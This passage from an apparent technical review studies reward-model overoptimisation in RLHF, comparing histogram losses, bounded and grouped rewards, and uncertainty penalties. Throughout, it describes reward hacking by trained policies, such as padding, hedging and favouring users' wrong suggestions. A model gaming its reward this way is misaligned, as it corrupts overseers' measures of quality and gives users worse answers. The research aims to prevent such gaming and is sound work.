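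They then restarted the policy's training with saved versions of the proxy. All the versions agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the starting policy, but after several hundred steps the later versions agreed with the expert more. Policies trained with the second and third versions did as well as one trained directly on the expert's scores, while the policy trained with the first version, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did worse. The versions therefore differed greatly in robustness despite fitting about equally well at the start, although the later ones had also been trained on more examples.

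Agreement on the current policy's stories was an imperfect guide too. Ye and Benton used it to predict how each training step would change the expert's score, and they overwhelmingly predicted improvement even when the score was falling. They suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, may be one reason.

### Misleading patterns in the labels

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, which might come from a cue such as length. If careful answers in the training data are both longer and better, a reward model that relies on length will predict the labels well. The policy can then learn to write longer answers that are no more careful, so length no longer indicates quality.

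A loss that helps a reward model fit the labels more closely may also make it fit such cues more closely. But it might instead help the model learn the subtler features of quality sooner. A network may learn simple cues like length first under any loss, and networks trained with HL-Gauss learned rapidly varying functions faster in the sine-wave test. No published experiment appears to have measured which effect is larger in a reward model.

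Strong reward models still depend on misleading cues. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader. They took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. All five also favoured answers in particular positions in a list and gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty.

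An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data that developers had selected to remove the original bias. Correcting one bias can also shift optimisation pressure to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either length or agreement with the user also made it exploit the other more.

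*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good and flawed responses. In the law and compliance pairs, the two responses were matched in length and structure. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of flaw. A model from the GRM family, whose training method had resisted overoptimisation in Yang and colleagues' experiments, scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs where the flawed one left out necessary caveats. Neither this test nor the audit compared loss functions or trained a policy against the reward models, so they don't show how quickly a policy would exploit these weaknesses.

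### Accurate reward models that teach poorly

A policy can learn little from an accurate reward model even without exploiting it. Razin and colleagues tested this by training five reward models on data with different shares of the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing any rankings. They then put all the scores on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each model. The policy's gold reward rose more slowly with the sixth model, which ranked every pair correctly, than with the less accurate models.

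Across these six models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better, with a correlation of 0.94. The choice of data for measuring accuracy also mattered. The reward model trained on none of the policy's own responses was 76% accurate on the standard data but only 59% accurate on those responses. Models with this pattern were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

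Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used small T5 language models and a single question-answering data set, and compared reward models saved at different points in training. The most accurate reached 69% to 77% accuracy, depending on the task. But the reward models used to score the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, so they may have ranked the policies wrongly. The researchers attribute the result to overfitting, but did not test that explanation separately.

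*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. These studies give developers good reason to check accuracy and the spread of scores on the policy's own responses. They are weaker evidence against premise 3, because a policy that learns slowly from its reward model may end up undertrained, which is a different failure from overoptimisation.

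### Scores alone and written feedback

Ye and Benton also compared two ways of training the proxy on the same number of graded stories. One proxy learned to reproduce the expert's full response, including the critique, the reasoning behind the score and the score. The other learned only the score, through an added output layer. With the score-only proxy, the policy became overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but only briefly. The full-response proxy was much more robust, and the policy trained on it matched the one trained directly on the expert's scores.

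The score-only proxy used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Its slope with respect to the score is therefore bounded, as the histogram loss's is, but overoptimisation still occurred. HL-Gauss could still help, because its gradients may be steadier in other ways.

It also does not isolate the effect of written feedback. The full-response proxy learned from much more text per story and wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only proxy gave a score directly. In another test, the researchers gave the proxy the expert's critique without the score, had it write new assessments, and trained it on those. This worked as well as including the score, which suggests much of the useful information was in the critique. They ran each method only once or twice and tested the score-only version only on stories.

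A written critique might give the proxy reward model the reason a story lost marks, such as a contradiction in the plot. A histogram loss doesn't add this kind of information, because an HL-Gauss target depends only on the score and the developer's settings.

### Differentiating through the reward model

Some image generators use the reward model in a different way. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image over many small steps, and developers can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the reward. They then pass that gradient back through the steps to the generator's parameters $\phi$:

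$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x,c)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image and $c$ is the prompt. Policy-gradient training uses only the reward model's scores, but training here also uses the slope of the score with respect to the image, $\nabla_x r$.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) explains that this method needs fewer samples than reinforcement learning but easily leads to reward hacking. When asked for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, the fine-tuned model produced images that scored highly but had lost nearly all variety in pose and background. The paper proves that, without a penalty or other restriction, a model maximises expected reward by always producing the single best-scoring image for each prompt. This holds for any method that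 maximises expected reward, even with a perfect reward model, so the proof shows a loss of variety but not necessarily of quality.

A KL penalty helped, but the right strength depended on the model. One image generator worked well with a strength of 10, while another broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

For a histogram-trained reward model, the slope with respect to the image is

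$$\nabla_x r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\,(m_i - r)\,\nabla_x \ell_i$$

Suppose the predicted distribution stays close to a Gaussian of fixed width $\sigma$ whose centre $\mu(x)$ depends on the image. Away from the ends of the range, the terms in $\sigma$ cancel and the slope of the reward is $\nabla_x \mu$. The formula for the reward therefore doesn't by itself make the slope gentler, so any difference from squared error must come from what the network learns.

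If training with a histogram loss produced a smoother reward, its slope would change less from one image to the next. Small steps would then keep moving the generator in a consistent direction, even when that direction led to an exploit. Smoothness could therefore speed up both real improvement and exploitation. This is an inference, because Jena and colleagues didn't compare reward models of different smoothness. It also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary RLHF, which doesn't use the reward gradient $\nabla_x r$.

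### Whether lower sensitivity could remove exploits

In ordinary regression, networks trained with a histogram loss changed their predictions less when their inputs changed slightly. A reward model with the same property might respond less to added emojis or padding, leaving a policy fewer ways to raise its score without improving its answers.

Liu and colleagues' editing method, HARVE, gives this idea some support. The reward models they tested calculate a score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final representation of the response and $w$ is a list of weights. They found pairs where a model scored the flawed response higher, averaged the differences in $h$ between the flawed and good versions, and removed the part of $w$ that pointed in those directions. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the share of pairs where the models scored the good response higher rose by 21 percentage points,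 and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 2.4 points.

Fein and colleagues also removed directions linked to particular biases, but from the representation instead of the weights. Removing the length direction reduced the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, their accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other problems.

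Both methods reduce sensitivity to selected features but not to most others. The regression experiments, however, measured sensitivity to small changes of every kind. Shrinking every score difference by the same factor would leave best-of-n's choices unchanged, as with soft labels.

The reply succeeds only if histogram training reduces the reward model's sensitivity to padding or flattery by a larger proportion than its sensitivity to real improvements. This difference would also have to persist on responses from a policy trained against the model, and lead to a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. Suppose that, with squared error, padding an answer adds 0.6 points and correcting a mistake adds 1.2, so a policy can make up for an uncorrected mistake by padding twice. If a histogram-trained model gave 0.3 and 0.6, padding twice would still be enough. If it gave 0.3 and 1.2, the policy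 would have to pad four times.

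## Limiting the range and the fineness of the reward

A histogram loss could also reduce exploitation by limiting the reward's range, whatever its effect on gradients. The reward is an average of bin centres, so no response can score above the last bin or below the first. This average varies continuously, so using bins does not make the reward ignore small differences. Developers can limit a reward's range or fineness without a histogram, and nearly all the evidence on these two properties comes from methods that do so.

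### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

With the default settings for a 0–4 rating scale, a histogram reward stays between −0.25 and 4.25. Reward models trained with squared error or the Bradley–Terry loss usually have a linear output with no such limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how a KL penalty can fail when the reward is unbounded.

The paper treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

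$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{\lambda x}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } \lambda > 0$$

If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs this policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the chance of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, for a fixed $c$. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

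$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

The table applies this with $c = 10$ to a heavy tail and to an exponential one, which counts as light:

| Chance of a reward above $x$ | Threshold $t$ | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light) | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light) | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

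In the second row, only one response in 100,000 comes from the extreme tail. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly improve quality, so almost all of the rise in reward is error.

A bounded reward rules this out. If rewards span a range $R$, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward at a KL divergence of $D$ to $R\sqrt{D/2}$. On the 0–4 scale, 0.0003 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.06 points. The bound has to apply to the reward for each response, as it does with a histogram. According to the paper, if developers instead apply a bounded function to the policy's average reward, nearly optimal policies can still have almost no gain in quality.

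It is less clear that reward models need this protection. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and according to the paper, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together. The paper also reports tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of sampled texts. Their scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a policy could exploit at a low KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, but so far nobody has found the failure in these models that a bounded range protects against.

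### Bad responses at the top of the scale

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, which best-of-20 sampling already reaches, the inequality allows a rise equal to the whole range of the reward. A bounded reward therefore still permits ordinary overoptimisation, in which a policy mostly produces poor responses that score close to the maximum.

Whether the limit helps depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Take the earlier flaw, a pattern in one response in 1,000 that adds 10 points to the score, and let all the other responses score 3. The best policy again weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the table gives the share of its responses that contain the pattern, first with an unlimited score of 13 and then with a score limited to 4.25:

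| KL penalty $\beta$ | Flawed share, score 13 | Flawed share, score 4.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The limit removes nearly all the damage at $\beta = 0.5$ but almost none at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-n benefits even less, because it uses only the order of the scores. A cap changes which response best-of-n picks only if good responses also reach the cap and tie with the flawed one.

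A cap can also introduce errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its rewards, it has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. This is a smaller concern for ratings, because the labels already have a minimum and a maximum.

### Bounding the reward after training

Developers can leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before the policy sees them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such transformations and proposed one called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, PAR samples $M$ responses from the reference policy and scores the new response against them:

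$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward can be the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that the new response beats a reference response. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores three points higher gets 0.95, and one that scores six points higher gets 0.998, so the reward rises quickly at first and then hardly at all.

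Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. They then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward given to the policy | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | None | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.03% |
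| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Move as scores rise | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1, on a moving scale | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, but its limits rose with the policy's average score, whereas a histogram's limits are fixed. The closest comparison to a histogram is a separate test in which Fu and colleagues capped scores at a fixed ceiling. Lower ceilings reduced overoptimisation, and so did raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. The experiments in the table used a penalty of only 0.005, which partly explains why the unchanged score did so badly.

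But a fixed range was not enough by itself. A sigmoid of the raw score, without subtracting the reference score, has the same limits as PAR but performed much worse. A sigmoid shifted so that it rose late and steeply led to reward hacking later in training. A histogram reward lacks PAR's gradual levelling-off, because moving from 3 to 4 earns as much as moving from 1 to 2. PAR's flat top may matter because the reward model was least reliable there. The model's predicted preferences tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, a score gap of 1.4 points, but less closely above that.

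Much of the benefit may come from the critic, which PPO trains to predict the policy's total reward. The critic's loss is a squared error, so very large rewards make its training unstable. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the total reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999, which makes the limit a million, so the steadier critic loss they recorded is stronger evidence than the proof.

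PAR helped less with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% using the unchanged score and ended near 62% with PAR. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which showed no sustained reward hacking, the unchanged score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Across the experiments, PAR did little to improve the best performance reached during training. Its main benefit was to keep the policy near that level for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before performance declines.

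### Bounding the reward during training

A penalty added to the Bradley–Terry loss can restrain the reward model's scores during training. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that, with hard comparison labels, widening the gap between the chosen and rejected scores always lowers the loss. They found that the length of the output layer's weight vector barely changed during training, while the difference between the model's representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew and became more variable. They attribute the reward model's poor performance on unfamiliar responses to this growing variation.

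Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the square of the average score in each training batch $B$ to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,c}) + r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2$$

This formula doesn't penalise extreme scores directly. Scores of 10 and −10 cancel, and training can bring the average to zero by shifting every score equally, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. According to the paper, the penalty's gradient for each response is proportional to that response's score. That would be true of a penalty on the average squared score, but the printed formula has the same gradient for every score in the batch. The method did reduce the variation in the representations, so either the penalty worked indirectly or the code differed from the formula.

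Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two reward models, one with the penalty and one without, and used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold model. The gold reward stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. This is direct evidence that changing the reward model's loss can delay overoptimisation, although the penalty does not involve a histogram.

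At the largest setting, $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty raised accuracy on the hardest pairs of the RM-Bench test from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 70.0% compared with 70.1%. In another experiment, policies trained with a penalised 8-billion-parameter reward model gave answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The comparison model was another group's published version, so differences in training could account for part of that gain.

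Other ways of restraining the scores worked less well. One loss stopped pushing two scores apart once their gap reached a set margin, but it only occasionally beat Bradley–Terry on responses from unfamiliar models. Dividing the gap by the size of the two scores made results worse in every test. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on a reward model for text and images, tested a related penalty on the sum of each pair's scores, with weights up to 0.1, but left it out of the final training method.

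### Why bins don't make the reward coarse

In the seven-bin example, moving 1% of the probability from the bin at 3 to the bin at 4 raises the reward by 0.01. The bins divide the training target, but the reward is a mean and can take any value between the first and last bin centres. Two equally good responses will therefore almost always get slightly different scores, as they would from a model with a single output.

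Reinforcement learning can turn those slight differences into a strong training signal. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight equally good answers whose scores differ by hundredths of a point produce updates as large as eight answers whose scores differ by whole points. Random differences average out over many prompts, but if the reward model consistently scores cautious wording higher, for example, the policy can learn that preference.

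*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem oversensitivity and illustrates it with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

They measure a reward model by two probabilities, treating any gap up to a tolerance $\epsilon$ as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response scores higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses count as tied. With $u$ for true quality,

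$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big), \qquad S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Most benchmarks assume that one response in each pair is better, so they test only whether the reward model scores that response higher. A model can therefore score 100% even if it never gives equally good responses the same reward.

### When a coarse reward is better in theory

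The main theorem assumes that responses are either good or bad, with nothing in between. A good response scores $s$ points more than a bad one on average, and each score also contains an error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Good responses then always outscore bad ones. If $\epsilon$ is measured in units of $s$, the two probabilities are

$$D = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2, \qquad S = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

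At a tolerance of 0.1, the raw score has a discriminative ability of 99.5% but a specificity of 19%. The average of the two is at most 5/6 at any tolerance. Replacing scores above the midpoint between the two groups with 1, and scores below it with 0, raises both measures to 100%.

This result assumes that the right threshold is known and that errors are too small for the groups to overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore prove a second version with normally distributed errors, in which a midpoint threshold still raises the average of the two measures but no longer preserves every correct ranking. For example, if the gap between the groups is two standard deviations of the error, the raw score ranks a good response above a bad one 92% of the time and below it 8%. The threshold ranks 71% of such pairs correctly, reverses 2.5% and ties the rest. It also ties 73% of pairs of equally good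 responses, which the raw score almost never ties.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed difference is compared with a false one. The theorem weights them equally. A missed difference produces a tie, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a false difference can train it in the wrong direction. Coarser rewards should therefore become more useful as the policy gets better at exploiting errors.

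### Grouping responses with similar scores

In practice nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and a fixed grid would separate scores of 2.49 and 2.51 if an edge fell between them. Viswanathan and colleagues instead group responses to the same prompt, using an existing reward model without retraining it:

1. Run the reward model four times on each response with 2% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and record how much the score varies.
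2. Treat each score as a normal distribution with that spread, and calculate the chance that two responses differ by less than a set amount $\Delta$.
3. Form groups in which this chance exceeds a cut-off $p^*$ for every pair.
4. Rank the groups by average score and give each response its group's rank as the reward.

For the Skywork models, $\Delta$ was 10 and $p^*$ was 0.8. Two responses with scores 6 points apart, each with a spread of 3, have an 83% chance of differing by less than 10, so they can share a group. If the scores are 8 points apart, the chance is 68%, so the responses stay in separate groups.

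Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 6 points means a 99.8% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, so the method overrides preferences that the reward model predicts with near certainty. Dropout also matters less than it seems to. When $p^*$ is above one half, more uncertainty can only keep responses apart, so the grouping depends mostly on the width $\Delta$. This fits the finding that varying the number of dropout samples from 3 to 12 made almost no difference.

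The researchers tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where several answers are equally correct. They counted scores within 10% of a prompt's normalised range as tied. The last column is the benchmark's own score, which is higher when a model places every correct answer above every wrong one, with a wide gap between the two groups.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability: raw / grouped | Specificity: raw / grouped | Benchmark score: raw / grouped |
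|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 97.4 | 42.4 / 52.5 | 80.2 / 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 96.0 | 45.2 / 50.4 | 71.4 / 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 82.6 | 41.4 / 78.5 | 67.7 / 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 85.4 | 35.4 / 56.0 | 49.4 / 43.7 |

Grouping raised specificity and lowered the benchmark's own score for all four models. The benchmark counts a prompt as failed if even one wrong answer ties with a correct one, so the ties that grouping creates lower the score sharply. A cruder method, splitting each prompt's responses at the median score, reduced discriminative ability to about 67%. Which measure is the better guide depends on how policies behave when they train on grouped rewards.

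### The hedging experiment

To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. They sampled responses to prompts with checkable instructions and sorted the responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most training pairs trained the reward model to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. The remaining pairs had two equally correct responses and trained it to prefer the hedged one. These spurious preferences made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in the other.

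With 20% spurious preferences and the raw reward, the policy at first followed instructions better, but then hedged more and more while its accuracy declined. In reply to a riddle, it first answered "a Casino possibly a nightclub" and later wrote sentences full of misplaced "possibly". With grouped rewards, the policy hedged less and kept its accuracy. With 10% spurious preferences, the raw reward still harmed accuracy, but less.

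Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the preferences were spurious, but very badly when 20% were. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping may sacrifice the main goal when the exploitable part of the reward is large.

The same reward model could become safer or far more exploitable depending on where the cap falls. Suppose following the instructions adds 3 points and hedging adds 2. With a cap of 3, a correct response earns the maximum without hedging, so hedging adds nothing. With a cap of 2, an incorrect but hedged response also earns the maximum, so following the instructions would add nothing.

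A histogram's support sets such a cap, but developers choose the support to fit the labels, before they know what the policy will exploit. If flattery alone brings a response close to the top rating, the limited range leaves little extra reward for also being correct. The clipping experiment shows that limiting the range can do harm as well as good, although it isn't an exact parallel because its limits depended on the distribution of scores.

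### Training policies on grouped rewards

In the final experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four existing reward models from the benchmark test to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half the prompts were ordinary user requests, and half came from mathematics and instruction-following data sets. They measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and one instruction-following test, at two strengths of KL penalty, with three runs of each setting. Grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

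The second of those figures is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only three runs. When Skywork V2 supplied the reward under the stronger KL penalty, average accuracy on the MATH test fell from 51.6% with raw scores to 33.4% with grouped ones. The drop didn't count as significant because the standard deviation was 28.3 points. In one run, the model had broken down and answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question. The same kind of failure also occurred with raw rewards.

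Some of the largest gains came from limiting the damage done by training. The policy scored 47.2% on MATH before training. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores under the stronger penalty reduced this to 20.8%, while training on grouped scores reduced it only slightly, to 45.1%. The difference is a large benefit for a developer with a poor reward model.

Grouping increased training time by about 15%, mostly because the reward model had to be run several times. It can also slow learning, because a prompt whose eight responses all fall into one group gives the policy no signal. All these results come from one base model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which rescales small differences in reward and so may make oversensitivity unusually harmful.

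None of the four reward models was trained with HL-Gauss, but the method needs only a score and an estimate of its spread, so developers could apply it to a histogram's mean. They would have to choose a new $\Delta$, because a width of 10 would put every response on a 0–4 scale in the same group.

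## Penalising responses whose predicted reward is uncertain

A histogram-trained reward model predicts a whole distribution of scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only its mean. Suppose the model assigns one response a score of 3 with certainty, and assigns another an even chance of a 1 or a 5. Both have a mean of 3, so the policy gets the same reward for either. Developers could instead lower the reward when the distribution is wide, to discourage responses whose scores are uncertain. However, an HL-Gauss prediction can be narrow and still be wrong.

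### A pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalised reward by imagining an adversary. The reward model predicts a distribution $p$ over scores. The adversary replaces it with a less favourable distribution $q$, but has to pay $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between the two. The response's reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

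$$\tilde r = \min_q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

The adversary's best choice is to multiply each score's probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The KL divergence is then $-\mathbb{E}_q[r]/\beta - \log C$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ and adding $\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ cancels the expected score, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = -\beta \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\, e^{-m_i/\beta}$$

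The second form is for a histogram with bin probabilities $h_i$ and centres $m_i$, and needs no sampling.

With $\beta = 1$, the response that is certain to deserve a 3 keeps its reward of 3, because moving any probability to another score would make the KL divergence infinite. For the other response, the adversary raises the probability of a 1 from 50% to 98.2%. The expected score falls to 1.07 and the KL divergence is 0.60 nats, so the reward is their sum, about 1.67.

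If the predicted distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. The table compares the exact reward for the response that might deserve a 1 or a 5 with this Gaussian version:

| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −17.00 |

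The exact reward approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score with nonzero probability as $\beta$ shrinks. The Gaussian formula has no such lower bound and can fall far below the lowest possible score.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. They probably should differ for a histogram, because KL coefficients are often 0.1 or less and a softmax gives every bin some probability. If a response has a mean reward close to 4 but the model puts one ten-billionth of the probability on a bin at 0, the reward falls to 2.3 with $\beta = 0.1$. Training hardly affects probabilities that small, so this reduction would be largely arbitrary. With a still smaller $\beta$, every response would score close to the lowest bin.

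Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward. It would give the uncertain response about 4.3. They argue for the pessimistic version as a defence against overoptimisation, but their paper is theoretical and they did not train any policies.

### What the width of an HL-Gauss prediction measures

The Gaussian width that developers choose for HL-Gauss carries over into every prediction. If the model fits its targets perfectly, and the effects of bins and truncation are negligible, a draw from its prediction is a label $s$ plus independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expectation then splits into two factors:

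$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-(s+\varepsilon)/\beta}\big] = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-s/\beta}\big] - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The last term is the same for every response. With $\sigma = 0.75$ and $\beta = 1$, it lowers every reward by 0.28 points. This doesn't change which response best-of-n selects or which policy is best under a KL penalty.

Only the spread of the labels themselves can change the ranking, and developers remove it if they average the ratings before building the target. Suppose half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5. Its average is 3, so it has the same target as a response that everyone rated 3. If developers instead build a separate target from each rating, the pessimistic rewards are 2.72 for the response everyone rated 3 and 1.39 for the disputed one.

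The spread that remains is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from people judging the same response differently. Overoptimisation has more to do with epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the reward model was trained on too few responses like the one it is scoring. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't resolve disagreement between people.

As a policy trains, it moves towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The histogram loss does not make predictions wider for these responses, because it compares predictions with targets only on the reward model's training data. For an unfamiliar padded answer, the model might predict a narrow distribution around 4 when annotators would give it a 2. The pessimistic reward would still be nearly 4, apart from the constant subtracted from every response's reward.

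### Penalising disagreement

Quantile regression lets a model learn the spread of its labels without a smoothing width. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict 19 quantiles, from the score that 5% of labels fall below to the score that 95% fall below. For quantile $\tau$, a label $s$ and a prediction $q$, the loss is

$$L_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(s-q) & \text{if } s \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-s) & \text{if } s < q \end{cases}$$

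At $\tau = 0.05$, the loss penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction ends up near the low end of the labels.

The model predicts these quantiles for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, and combines them with a gating network, as Lenovo's reward model does. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts a single value for each attribute. The quantile model did better on the difficult chat and reasoning questions and slightly worse on safety.

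The model combines attributes by averaging their quantiles at the same level, so its final spread can hide disagreement between them. If one attribute is certain to score 0 and another is certain to score 1, equal weights make every combined quantile 0.5, and the final distribution looks certain even though the attributes conflict.

Dorka then trained two policies with 8 billion parameters. One received the mean of the predicted distribution as its reward, and the other received $-\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda r}]$. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the second reward ranks responses in the same order as the pessimistic reward. After training, the risk-averse policy had higher values for the lowest quantiles and a similar mean. But both results were measured with the reward model used to train the policies, and there was no independent measure of quality. A policy trained to raise those low quantiles could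 do so by exploiting the model's errors.

Dorka says that the method models disagreement between labels, not uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Penalising responses that people disagree about can be worthwhile even with a perfect reward model, if developers want to avoid answers that some users would find very bad. It may also discourage useful answers on subjects where people reasonably differ.

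Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, also concerns disagreement. Dorka describes it as attributing conflicting choices to hidden context, such as annotators' differing values, and learning a distribution of rewards from comparisons alone. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty estimates for reward models, groups it with methods that capture label disagreement. A wide predicted distribution can show that people disagree about a response, but the model may predict a narrow distribution for a response unlike those in its training data.

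### Ensembles and shared errors

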